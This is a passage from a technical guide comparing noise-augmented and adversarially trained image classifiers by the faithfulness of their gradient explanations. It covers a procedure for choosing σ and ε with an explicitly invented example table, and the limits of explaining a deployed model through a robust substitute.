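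A robust network has to be trained only once, and its plain gradient then takes one backward pass per explanation. SmoothGrad needs no retraining but takes about 50 backward passes per explanation, so the robust network can require less total computation if people request enough explanations.

### What the lost accuracy buys

Robust training appears to give the most benefit per point of accuracy lost when the budget is small. In experiments by Lunk and colleagues, a small budget shrank the gradient with little loss of accuracy. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, the weakest per-pixel attack gave a better DiffROAR score than the stronger ones. The artificial task shows the same pattern. A budget of 0.01 halves the weights of the weak features and lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and removing the other half lowers it by another 3.5.

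Srinivas and colleagues found that excessive robustness can damage both accuracy and the gradient. They suggest that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how robust the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs is. They also measured resemblance rather than faithfulness, and faithfulness could peak at a different strength of training.

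A network can lose accuracy without gaining a better gradient. Adversarial training cut the clean accuracy of Bhusal and colleagues' Imagenette network by 25.5 points, but the ROAD score of its plain gradient didn't change. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR kept rising with the perturbation budget on all four of their datasets. Because these results are so inconsistent, taking a value of σ or ε from someone else's paper isn't safe.

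### Choosing σ and ε

A value of σ and a value of ε are not directly comparable, but one can compare what each buys for the same loss of accuracy. This takes a plot with clean accuracy on one axis and a faithfulness score on the other:

1. Train a standard network, several networks with different values of σ, and several with different values of ε. Use the same architecture and data throughout, and at least three random seeds per setting.
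2. Measure each network's clean accuracy on validation images that played no part in training.
3. Measure the faithfulness of its gradient on a common set of images, with a score that allows comparison between networks. The rank correlation that Hesse and colleagues use is a reasonable choice.
4. Plot one curve for σ and one for ε, both starting from the standard network, and show the spread between seeds.
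5. Discard every setting that another setting beats on both accuracy and faithfulness.
6. Decide how much accuracy the application can spare, and take the most faithful setting within that limit.
7. Repeat both measurements on fresh test images, since the best of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

If the common set contains only images that every network classifies correctly, it is better to leave out any very inaccurate network. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this choice.

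| Training | Clean accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.40 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 94.2% | 0.46 |
| Noise, σ = 0.10 | 92.0% | 0.50 |
| Noise, σ = 0.25 | 85.0% | 0.49 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 94.0% | 0.52 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 92.5% | 0.58 |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 89.5% | 0.60 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.0% | 0.55 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 gives higher accuracy and a better score than either of the two stronger noise settings. A budget of 8/255 is a worse choice than 4/255. If the application can tolerate losing three points of accuracy, the best remaining choice is 2/255. Raising the budget to 4/255 would lower accuracy by another three points and improve the score by 0.02, which may not be a real gain if scores vary by that much between seeds. If the application can tolerate losing only 0.8 points, noise with σ = 0.05 is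 the best choice.

Making the plot takes a lot of computing. With three seeds for each of the eight settings, the standard and noise-trained networks need 12 ordinary training runs. If each attack takes ten steps, the 12 adversarial runs take as much computing as another 108 ordinary runs. It therefore makes sense to try the small budgets first and stop when both accuracy and faithfulness are falling.

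### Explaining a substitute model

This assumes that the robust network makes the predictions. A hospital could instead keep using its more accurate standard network for predictions and train a robust one only to produce explanations. The gradients may then be faithful to the robust network, but that network did not make the predictions being explained.

If the deployed network has 95% accuracy and the substitute has 90%, they disagree on at least 5% of the test images and possibly on as many as 15%. Where they disagree, the substitute can't be used to explain the deployed network's prediction because it makes a different one. Even where they agree, they may rely on different features. In the artificial task, the best standard classifier and the one that uses only the strong feature give the same answer for about 95% of examples. The gradient of the second classifier never shows the weak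 features, although they supply most of the first classifier's evidence.

A substitute therefore can't help someone justify a past decision, find out why the deployed network made a mistake, or check whether that network relies on something it shouldn't. It can still help a researcher whose question is about the data. The hospital can either deploy the robust network and accept its extra errors, or keep the standard network and test it directly, for example by changing parts of the scan and recording how the output responds.
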